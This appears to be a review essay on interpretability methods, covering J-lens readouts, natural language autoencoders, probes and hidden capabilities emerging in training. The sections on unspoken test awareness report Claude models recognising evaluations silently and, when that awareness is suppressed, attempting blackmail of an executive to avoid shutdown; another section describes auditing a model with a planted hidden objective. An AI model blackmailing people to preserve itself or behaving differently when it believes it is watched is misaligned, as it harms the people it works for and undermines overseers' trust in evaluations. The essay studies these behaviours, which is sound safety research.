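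The researchers also tested whether J-lens directions matter more than other encodings of the same concept. The J-space is the set of states formed by adding nonnegative multiples of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. For each concept, the researchers built a direction from average hidden states, without using the J-lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance for concepts the model had to name, and about 10–15% for intermediate steps in two-step questions.

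| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five when naming its choice | New answer on top in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of what a probe would detect therefore lies outside the part that determines these answers. The last row suggests that this remainder affects them mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

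Whether a model uses a J-lens direction also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks. A researcher who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the model did not use the concept.

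A concept can also be missing from the J-lens while the model relies on it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. An empty J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that a hidden state lacks the information.

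### What breaks when researchers disable the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the edit would affect its intermediate steps rather than just block its answer.

With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected. Translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unedited Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

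The edit removed only ten directions at a time, although Anthropic describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. Anthropic says the model could still recall simple facts, but its scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell below Haiku's. The division between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't was observed on particular tests, and Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a new task will need it.

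They compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which one theory of consciousness describes as a small store of information that many processes in the human brain can use. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and none of the results above depend on the comparison.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda and two other researchers fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, using 25 texts. They reproduced the translation and spelling-error results, had moderate success with instructions to hold a concept in mind, and found a weak effect when they swapped an item the model had chosen. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

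Swaps worked on two-step questions, but swapping in the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. In Qwen, then, the intermediate swap may work partly by inserting the answer, an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read, but he does not accept every claim about the J-space's structure.

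The Qwen experiments also show that what the J-lens can return depends on the model's vocabulary. The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can return a phrase only if the phrase is a single token. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made the model miss more puns.

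In a separate attempt with GPT-2, the logit lens clearly outperformed the J-lens. It did better at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter version. Fitting the J-lens to the smaller version with 150 texts instead of 30 made no difference.

That attempt mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next word. The J-lens did worst on this in Anthropic's tests too, so the result does not contradict the paper. A bigger problem is that the J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, and the gap grew with distance on the larger version of the model. But neither measure tests for concepts the model never writes, and both versions are tiny by current standards. The attempt is good evidence against using the J-lens to predict text in small models, but provides little evidence about whether it finds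 unwritten intermediate steps in large ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole paragraphs, using two extra copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer V, receives a hidden state in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in under 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to produce the original state. Training the two together minimises

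L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h

To make the error easier to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means that the system does no better than always giving the average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when its descriptions lead to a smaller error. Starting from unmodified copies made the verbalizer write nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. That brought FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

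The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states referred to Russian long before the reply began. In a message that mentioned vodka, they did so even before that word appeared. The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in its original language.

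The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its state at the end of the first line suggested that the second would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed a state from each version of the description, and steered the model along the difference between the two states. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the method succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the hidden state with the one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme.

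### How a good reconstruction can come with false sentences

The descriptions often contain false details. The one for the couplet, for example, quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

The objective explains how this can happen, because it scores the description as a whole. Suppose a state has two entries, 3t and 0.3d. Here t is 1 or −1 depending on the topic of the text, d is 1 or −1 depending on some detail, and both are random. The total variance is 9 + 0.09 = 9.09. If the verbalizer always names the topic correctly but guesses the detail, the best reconstructor ignores the guess, and the remaining error is 0.09. The FVE is then

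1 − 0.09 / 9.09 = 0.99

although half the statements about the detail are false.

A false sentence can improve the reconstruction score. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. The name still indicates the subject, so it can help a reconstructor get closer to the right state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

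The fluency of the descriptions isn't evidence that they are accurate. The verbalizer is a language model that learned its style from summaries written in response to a prompt about what a model must be "thinking about", and a penalty during training keeps its writing close to that starting point. In early runs that skipped the summaries, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising, so reconstruction does not require readable language.

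That result could also mean that the two copies share a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

In practice, researchers trust broad themes more than specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions more than those that appear once. True claims did recur more often, but researchers could measure this only for claims about the input, which a reader can check, and not for claims about what the model suspects.

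An FVE of 0.6–0.8 also leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states. The two studies mostly used different models, but a reconstruction could be good overall and still miss the part that matters most for a model's reasoning.

### Whether verbalizers recover silent arithmetic

A test of three openly available natural language autoencoders, for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, found this kind of weakness. The models had to answer about 900 school math competition problems immediately, without writing out any steps. The researchers then checked the verbalizer's description of the hidden state just before each answer for signs of the calculation.

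On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each got 45 right. The Qwen verbalizer was much less informative than the other two.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among other numbers or alone | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
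| Something like a coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Even the coherent descriptions may not describe a calculation the model performed. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and the answer from the hidden state could generate plausible steps between them, which is easier when the answer is right. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten imitations led to reconstructions as accurate as those from the real description.

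They also varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup, and compared the reconstructions with the average state across all the versions. For all three autoencoders, the average was closer to the true states than the reconstructions were, so FVE was negative for these differences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reached an FVE of 0.71 with Gemma 3 27B on more varied text. A high score on varied text mainly shows that the system can tell very different texts apart, but following a calculation requires it to distinguish states that differ by one number.

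The models may not have calculated much silently, since Gemma and Llama answered fewer than a fifth of all the problems correctly. The J-lens did better with a stronger model and a simpler problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens returned 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, and activation patching showed that each number mattered at the depth where it appeared. But this was one of the results Nanda's team could not repeat on Qwen.

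### Finding a hidden motive

Natural language autoencoders have also helped an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same planted objective as in Marks and colleagues' blind audit. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in the models that rate answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder but no access to the training data. With other interpretability tools instead, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

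This is a real improvement from a low base. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created the verbalizer from the target model, so it had also learned about the invented study, and descriptions that named the study might have come from the verbalizer's own memory rather than the hidden state. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the models that had them, even though its verbalizer presumably had the same knowledge.

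That dependence on the layer is also a practical problem. The researchers chose the layer that worked because earlier research had found the relevant concept there, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such guidance. The autoencoder helped the agent explain the odd behaviours it had found but did not help it find many more.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

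One scenario tests whether Claude, working as an email assistant, will blackmail an executive after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails, the J-lens returned "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and similar words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180.

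Nanda points out a simpler explanation, that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test". A model that has written that it is being tested will behave differently afterwards. The unedited runs provide some evidence against this, because the model never mentioned a test in about 52 of them and did not resort to blackmail in any of those. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be about 2%. However, the runs in which the model didn't mention a test without the edit may differ in other ways, so the experiment does not settle the question. The model still refused in 93% of the edited runs, usually on ethical grounds.

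Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to measure how often Opus 4.6 registered a test. For each transcript they took descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any one of them referred to a test. Anthropic reports these rates:

- On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 16% of transcripts showed awareness, although the model never said so.
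- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the rate was 26%.
- In real conversations on Claude.ai, from users who had agreed to the use of their data, it was below 1%.

The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. In another sample of real use, two of 50 internal coding sessions counted as showing awareness, and both were about designing evaluations.

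The researchers can't check these figures against what the model registered, so they tested whether the rate moved in the expected direction. Steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences could be noise.

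These checks support comparisons between evaluations better than they support the percentages themselves. A transcript counts as aware if awareness is mentioned at just one of 50 positions, so the rate is very sensitive to rare descriptions. If mentions were independent, a 0.6% chance at each position would produce a rate of 26%. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because few of the 50 positions fell near the statement.

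The grading also counted as aware some descriptions that only identified a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and one that called a question "GPQA-style", after a science benchmark. A model can recognise where a question probably came from without believing that it is being tested. The recognition might also not be the target model's, since the verbalizer could infer the source from the content of the hidden state. Making a prompt more realistic would lower the rate whichever model recognised the source.

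## Small models in which ability precedes behaviour

To find out whether a model had an ability before its answers showed it, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training, because the finished model's hidden states can't show this. They also need a task for which they know exactly what the training data left out. They can get both by training small models on artificial data.

### Small blue circles

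In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models to draw coloured circles. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A short list of numbers, called the conditioning vector, served as the prompt and specified the circle's colour and size. The training set contained 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which appeared in no training image.

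Park and colleagues describe each image as a point in a concept space, whose axes are the independent properties that determine the image. If colour runs from 0 (red) to 1 (blue) and size from 0 (large) to 1 (small), the training data cover (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test is (1, 1). A model has the capability to alter a concept if, starting from any class of images in the training data, it can produce the class that differs only in that concept. The definition does not require a particular way of prompting the model, so it allows edits to the model's internal states.

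The researchers trained classifiers to recognise colour and size, and used them to place the generated images in concept space. The classifiers took the finished images as input rather than hidden states, so the experiment measures what a network can be made to draw, not what a probe can decode from it.

How fast a model learns a concept depends on its concept signal, which measures how much the image changes when the concept changes. If G(z) is the image produced by concept values z, the signal for concept i is

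σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

The researchers could adjust the strength of a concept's signal directly. With a weak colour signal, red and blue had the red-green-blue values (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). With a strong one, they had (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so ignoring colour increased the training loss much more. The stronger a concept's signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to get that concept right in the unseen class.

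### The turn in the learning path

Park and colleagues asked the model for a small blue circle at many points in training and plotted where the resulting images fell in concept space. The path first headed towards small red circles if size had the stronger signal, or towards large blue ones if colour did. They call this concept memorisation, because the model responds to an unfamiliar request with something close to a class it has seen. The path then turned sharply towards small blue circles.

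The researchers suspected that the model acquired the new capability at the turn. They could reproduce the shape of the paths with simple equations, but the good fit does not explain the turn, because the equations build it in by moving the target for the weaker concept from the wrong value to the right one around a chosen time.

A path can also bend without any sudden event. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, studied networks that only have to copy their input, after training on clusters of points that each lie along one axis. The test point combines all the clusters. For a network with a single linear layer, the share of the way that concept k has come by time t is approximately

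1 − e^(−aₖt), where aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

Here μₖ is the strength of the concept's signal, σₖ is the spread of the data along the concept's axis (not the concept signal defined above), and s is the number of clusters. With two clusters, signals of 1 and 2, and negligible spread, the rates are 0.5 and 2. At t = 1, the weaker concept is 39% of the way to its target and the stronger one is 86% of the way. At t = 2, the figures are 63% and 98%. The path leans towards the stronger concept and then bends back, although both concepts improve smoothly from the start.

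In networks with more layers, the output may first move towards the unseen combination, then turn towards a training cluster, and only later come back. Yang and colleagues call the first stage an "illusion of generalizing". In the circle task, this would correspond to images becoming bluer because the input for size affects the output's colour. The output moves in the right direction, but the network isn't yet using the colour it was asked for. When Yang and colleagues repeated the circle experiment, they saw the same change of direction, and the error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again.

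The path alone therefore can't show when the model gained the ability. To find that out, Park and colleagues needed to get the right image out of a model that did not yet produce it when prompted.

### Drawing the missing circle early

They compared ordinary prompting with two other methods, using checkpoints from five training runs with different random starting weights.

One method, overprompting, exaggerates the input. Instead of asking for the usual blue, (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers asked for more extreme blues, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The other method edits the vector h that the model computes from the request:

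h' = h + α h_blue − β h_large

The terms h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that lie along a "blue" direction and a "large" direction, so the edit strengthens one and weakens the other.

With ordinary prompting, some runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned to. With either of the other methods, all five runs could draw them from about 6,000 steps, which was roughly when the path turned. Neither method worked before then.

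The comparison somewhat favours the interventions. For overprompting, the researchers reported the best result among five colours, including the ordinary blue. For the edit, they tried four values of α and four of β. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, but it can't explain the main finding, because the same search failed at earlier checkpoints. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers built the "blue" direction from the extreme blue they also used as the strongest exaggerated input.

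A variant of the experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but hid the colour in half of the descriptions of red triangles. They tested the models on drawing blue triangles. With overprompting, accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 steps. With ordinary prompting, three of five runs were still failing after 2,000 steps.

They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. They trained the model on men with and without hats and women without hats, and tested whether it could generate women with hats. Ordinary prompting had not worked after 2 million training steps, but edits to the conditioning began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps. In another CelebA test, the unseen class was smiling women. The model's learning path turned there too, but ordinary prompting had still not fully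 succeeded after 2 million steps.

### Revealing an ability or supplying part of one

Whether these results show a hidden capability depends on how much of the correct image's content comes from the intervention rather than the network. The request already includes "small" and "blue", so exaggerating the blue adds no information about what to draw, and it contains none about how to draw it. By the test applied earlier to edits of hidden states, the content comes from the network.

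The edit could still have worked through some abnormal internal state, like the misleading swaps in language models. Overprompting makes this less likely because it changes only the input, although that input is also outside the training range.

A more serious difficulty is that an ability can be partly present. Suppose c is the requested colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), s is the requested size (0 for large, 1 for small), and the model draws the colour

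c × (1 − m s)

The number m measures how strongly the model ignores colour when the circle is small. In every training image either c or s is 0, so the formula fits all the training data whatever m is. At m = 1, small circles are always red, however exaggerated the request for blue. Suppose m then falls steadily to 0, and the classifier counts a circle as blue if its colour is above 0.5. An exaggerated request for a small blue circle, with c = 2.5, works once m is below 0.8, earlier than an ordinary request, which works only once m is below 0.5.

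In this example, exaggeration succeeds earlier than ordinary prompting, although nothing special happens at either moment. Between m = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the model responds to colour in small circles, but too weakly for ordinary prompting to succeed. The intervention reveals that response and makes up for its weakness. It would be misleading to say the model had fully acquired the ability at m = 0.8 and only had to learn to express it afterwards.

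Park and colleagues propose that the model learns in two stages. First the main network becomes able to combine the concepts, and then the model learns to connect ordinary requests to that ability. To test this, they put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints of the same run. This module is a small network that converts the conditioning vector into the form the main network uses.

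In some of the five runs but not the others, ordinary requests then produced small blue circles from about the same step as the other two methods. Park and colleagues report that the transplant works when the final model can itself respond to ordinary requests. That makes sense, because an embedding module that never learned to handle the unseen combination can't help an earlier checkpoint do so. In their appendix, they claim only that the two parts might have separate roles in some runs.

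The transplanted module has had thousands more steps of training, so it supplies something the earlier network lacked. But if the rest of that network draws small blue circles as soon as it gets a better version of the request, it must already have been able to draw them. The runs in which the transplant worked are therefore good evidence for the two stages. In the other runs, overprompting and the edit show that the model could be made to draw the unseen class, but not which part of the model prevented this when it was prompted normally.

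The early models count as competent if the "ideal conditions" for judging competence include exaggerated requests. Including them seems reasonable because the researchers can apply one simple rule, exaggerating whatever colour the request names.

### Grokking in modular addition

The best-known case of internal progress before a change in behaviour is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it answers new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had made around 10,000 passes through the training data.

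The researchers worked out how the finished network does the sum. It represents each number as a set of angles and adds them by means of trigonometric identities. The score it gives to a possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k, the key frequencies. If c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, its largest possible value. For a wrong answer, the cosines are smaller and partly cancel.

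Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could go back and measure how much of it existed at each point in training. They used two edits to the network's output:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the parts of the output that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the general algorithm can do the task without help from memorised answers.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if memorised answers are enough.

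| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's answers look the same, but its correct answers on the training examples depend increasingly on the general algorithm. Its performance improves suddenly during cleanup, when it loses its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

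Restricted loss resembles the interventions on the circle models, because it shows how well a network would do if some interference were removed. It also helps the network, because the researchers chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network, and keeping only the terms that depend on a + b builds in part of the structure of addition. However, restricted loss stayed high throughout the period when the network was memorising its training examples, so the edit can't produce the general solution from memorised answers alone.

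Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This works well for explaining how an ability developed but not for warning that one is about to appear. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. The input is a list of random bits, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of a few of them, say three out of 50. The network has to learn which three. Identifying only two of them doesn't improve its answers, because the third is equally likely to make the product 1 or −1.

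Many kinds of network learned the task, and most stayed at chance for a long time before their error dropped rapidly. Two results suggest that they were not searching at random for the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but no run did in a million trials. The time a network needed also depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

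What happens instead is that training strengthens the weights on the relevant bits a little at a time. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values grew gradually while the accuracy stayed flat. Barak and colleagues also proved that progress of this kind can be almost invisible in the error. Their idealised network divides the bits into groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the weight v on each relevant bit follows

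dv/dt = v², so v = 1 / (1 − t)

The weights on the irrelevant bits do not change. If each group has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add up to a random number, typically about 10 in size, which can obscure the relevant bit's contribution.

| Time t | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |

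By t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but a researcher would need at least tens of thousands of test questions to notice any difference in the answers.

At t = 0.5, the network has made progress towards computing the product but mostly cannot do so yet. Unlike the result of the circle experiment, this can be explained without assuming that the network already has an ability that its output doesn't show.

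### Whether the internal change is sudden

Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking in two respects. Grokking experiments usually test a network on new examples of the same kind as its training data, while the circle experiment tests a combination absent from the training data. They also argue that the internal change in grokking is gradual, whereas their models acquire the ability suddenly, even in their internal representations.

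The second contrast is less secure because the studies measured different things. Nanda et al. and Barak et al. tracked continuous quantities computed from the network's outputs or weights. Park et al. tracked how often a classifier recognised the right colour and size in finished images, after choosing the best of several interventions. That score could jump when a quantity inside the network passed some threshold, even if the quantity itself grew smoothly.

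Yang and colleagues' theory shows how this could happen. In their two-layer network, if one ignores the interactions between concepts, the weight w that carries a concept follows

dw/dt = 2a w (1 − w)

A small weight grows by the same factor in each unit of time. If it starts at one millionth, it stays below 0.1 for nearly three quarters of the time it takes to reach 0.9. The process could fairly be called either sudden or gradual, because the concept seems to appear abruptly after a long delay on an ordinary plot, while a logarithmic plot shows steady growth from the start.

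One way to settle the question for the circle models would be to find the weakest exaggeration that works at each checkpoint. In the example with m, that minimum falls smoothly as the model improves. If the ability appears all at once, the minimum should drop abruptly from above every strength tried to near its final value. The published curves give only the best result across strengths, so they can't show which happened.

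*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) offers further evidence of gradual change in small transformers that add neighbouring numbers in a list. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the network's attention that went to the numbers it needed for each answer. This share was already rising between training steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling and had not yet suddenly dropped.

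They also gave a new network some of the finished network's parts. With the finished attention weights and embeddings in place, the remaining layers learned the task quickly and without a plateau. The finished MLP did not help like this, and neither did the finished embeddings and readout without the attention weights. Learning where to attend was therefore the slow part. Unlike the transplant in the circle models, this experiment retrained the other layers from random weights, so it shows that those layers can learn quickly once the attention is right, but not that they had already learned their part during the plateau.

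### Later tests

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) tested whether steering can produce images that prompting can't. They trained models on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another and removed some concepts from the training data. When no training image had a square in front, prompting could not produce a red triangle behind a green square. Adding a fixed vector to the encoded prompt produced that image more than half the time.

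This supports the idea that a model can draw more than prompting reveals, but the vector plays a larger role here than in the circle experiment. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues optimised it using images of the combination they wanted, so it could supply some of what the model lacked.

The steering vector can't have supplied the whole ability, because steering often failed. When the training captions left out several of the properties, average accuracy with steering stayed below 30%. Success also fell sharply when a concept appeared in less than about 1% of the training images. If the vector could produce any picture by itself, success would not depend so much on what the model had learned. The study examined how the amount of data affects trained models, so it does not test whether the ability arises suddenly during training.

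*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) extracts separate concepts from a trained diffusion model, combines them mathematically, and uses the result to guide the model towards an unseen combination. The paper concludes that the model had encoded such combinations. The method is good evidence that the model had encoded the separate concepts, but weaker evidence that it could have combined them itself, because an added procedure does that.

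In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models at the point where they became able to complete a prompt correctly. They copied the attention patterns for that prompt from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. With patterns from up to 16 attention heads, the earlier model recovered most of the improvement. This shows that the earlier model could use the right information once its attention was directed there. It does not reveal a hidden capability in Park and colleagues' sense, because the copied patterns supplied what the earlier model had not learned, which was where in the prompt to attend.

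In Baherwani and colleagues' models, the step at which an ability appeared varied widely with the random starting weights, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. In the circle experiment, the step at which ordinary prompting began to work varied in the same way, but the hidden ability appeared at about the same step in every run. Baherwani and colleagues did not look for a hidden stage with similarly regular timing, so their results neither contradict the hypothesis nor support the idea that abilities appear at consistent steps in training.

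Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used probes instead of interventions. A 30-million-parameter network had to follow chains of relations in an invented world, as in "the teacher of Anna's brother". One version took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations and then only eight to master chains of four. While it was learning the three-relation chains, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-relation questions correctly. Lam-Muir points out that it may have learned something that made the next stage easy, rather than the longer chains themselves.

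Lam-Muir then trained probes to predict the right answer to questions the network had not yet answered correctly. For this version, the probes were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained network and 4.8% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. In another version, which used symbols instead of English-like sentences, the probes were right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained network and the baseline. Some information about the answer was present early, but far too little to say that the network had worked it out.

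Lam-Muir could not fairly track the probes' accuracy through training, because a question counted only until the network got it right, so the easier questions kept dropping out. A change in accuracy could have come from the network or from the changing set of questions. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that covered all 40 possible answers over several checkpoints, found none, and did not report a curve. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every checkpoint the same request, whether or not the model could already answer it.

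## Dating what language models learn during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. Several developers have released checkpoints from throughout this stage. Some small models trained on artificial data acquire an ability before their behaviour shows it, and researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether real language models do the same. They usually fit a probe at every checkpoint and plot its accuracy beside a behavioural score. These two curves are rarely enough to show that the model learned a concept before it learned to express it, even if the probe's accuracy rises first.

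### A probe at every checkpoint

In *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained linear classifiers to predict grammatical labels, such as parts of speech, from the hidden states. They also tested the model's behaviour without a classifier, for example by checking whether it scored a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on random vectors and on older word vectors that ignore context.

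On the classifier tests, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. The model learned subject–verb agreement at least as quickly on the behavioural tests. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and on many tests of reasoning it barely improved.

Liu and colleagues tested grammar with both probes and behaviour, but facts only through behaviour, which makes the two harder to compare. In one set of fact tests, the model had to rank the missing word above every other word in its vocabulary. The late date for facts could mean that the model learned them late, or that it learned them earlier but took longer to rank the right word first. For grammar, the two kinds of test agreed. But the result is stated in terms of 20% of training, or 200,000 steps, which is too coarse to show a delay of a few hundred steps between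 learning grammar and using it in output.

### When a concept moves

The way a hidden state encodes a concept can also change from one checkpoint to the next. Let c be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Suppose the hidden state encodes c along (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and along (0, 1) at the second, while the readout computes its margin from (0, 1) at both.

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
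|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (c, 0) | (0, c) |
| Probe refitted at each checkpoint | perfect | perfect |
| Probe frozen after the first checkpoint | perfect | chance |
| Margin | 0 | c |
| Model's answers | chance | perfect |

The refitted probe can decode the concept from the first checkpoint, but the model doesn't answer correctly until the second. The frozen probe alone would suggest that the model forgot the concept just as it began to answer correctly, because that probe tests only whether the concept is still encoded in the same way. The refitted probe tests whether the concept is decodable at each checkpoint.

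In real networks, the directions that represent concepts move during training. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked visual concepts through the pretraining of CLIP and found that their directions rotated at all five layers it examined. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. The researchers then ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, between the two sets of hidden states. This required no labels and restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, which shows that the information was still there in different coordinates. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so real drift is more complicated than the two-number example.

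Some frozen probes stay accurate much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmark questions. A probe trained at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. But that probe was trained 15% of the way through training, when the hidden states may already have settled. Its predictions may also have partly reflected how hard each question was, which doesn't change during training.

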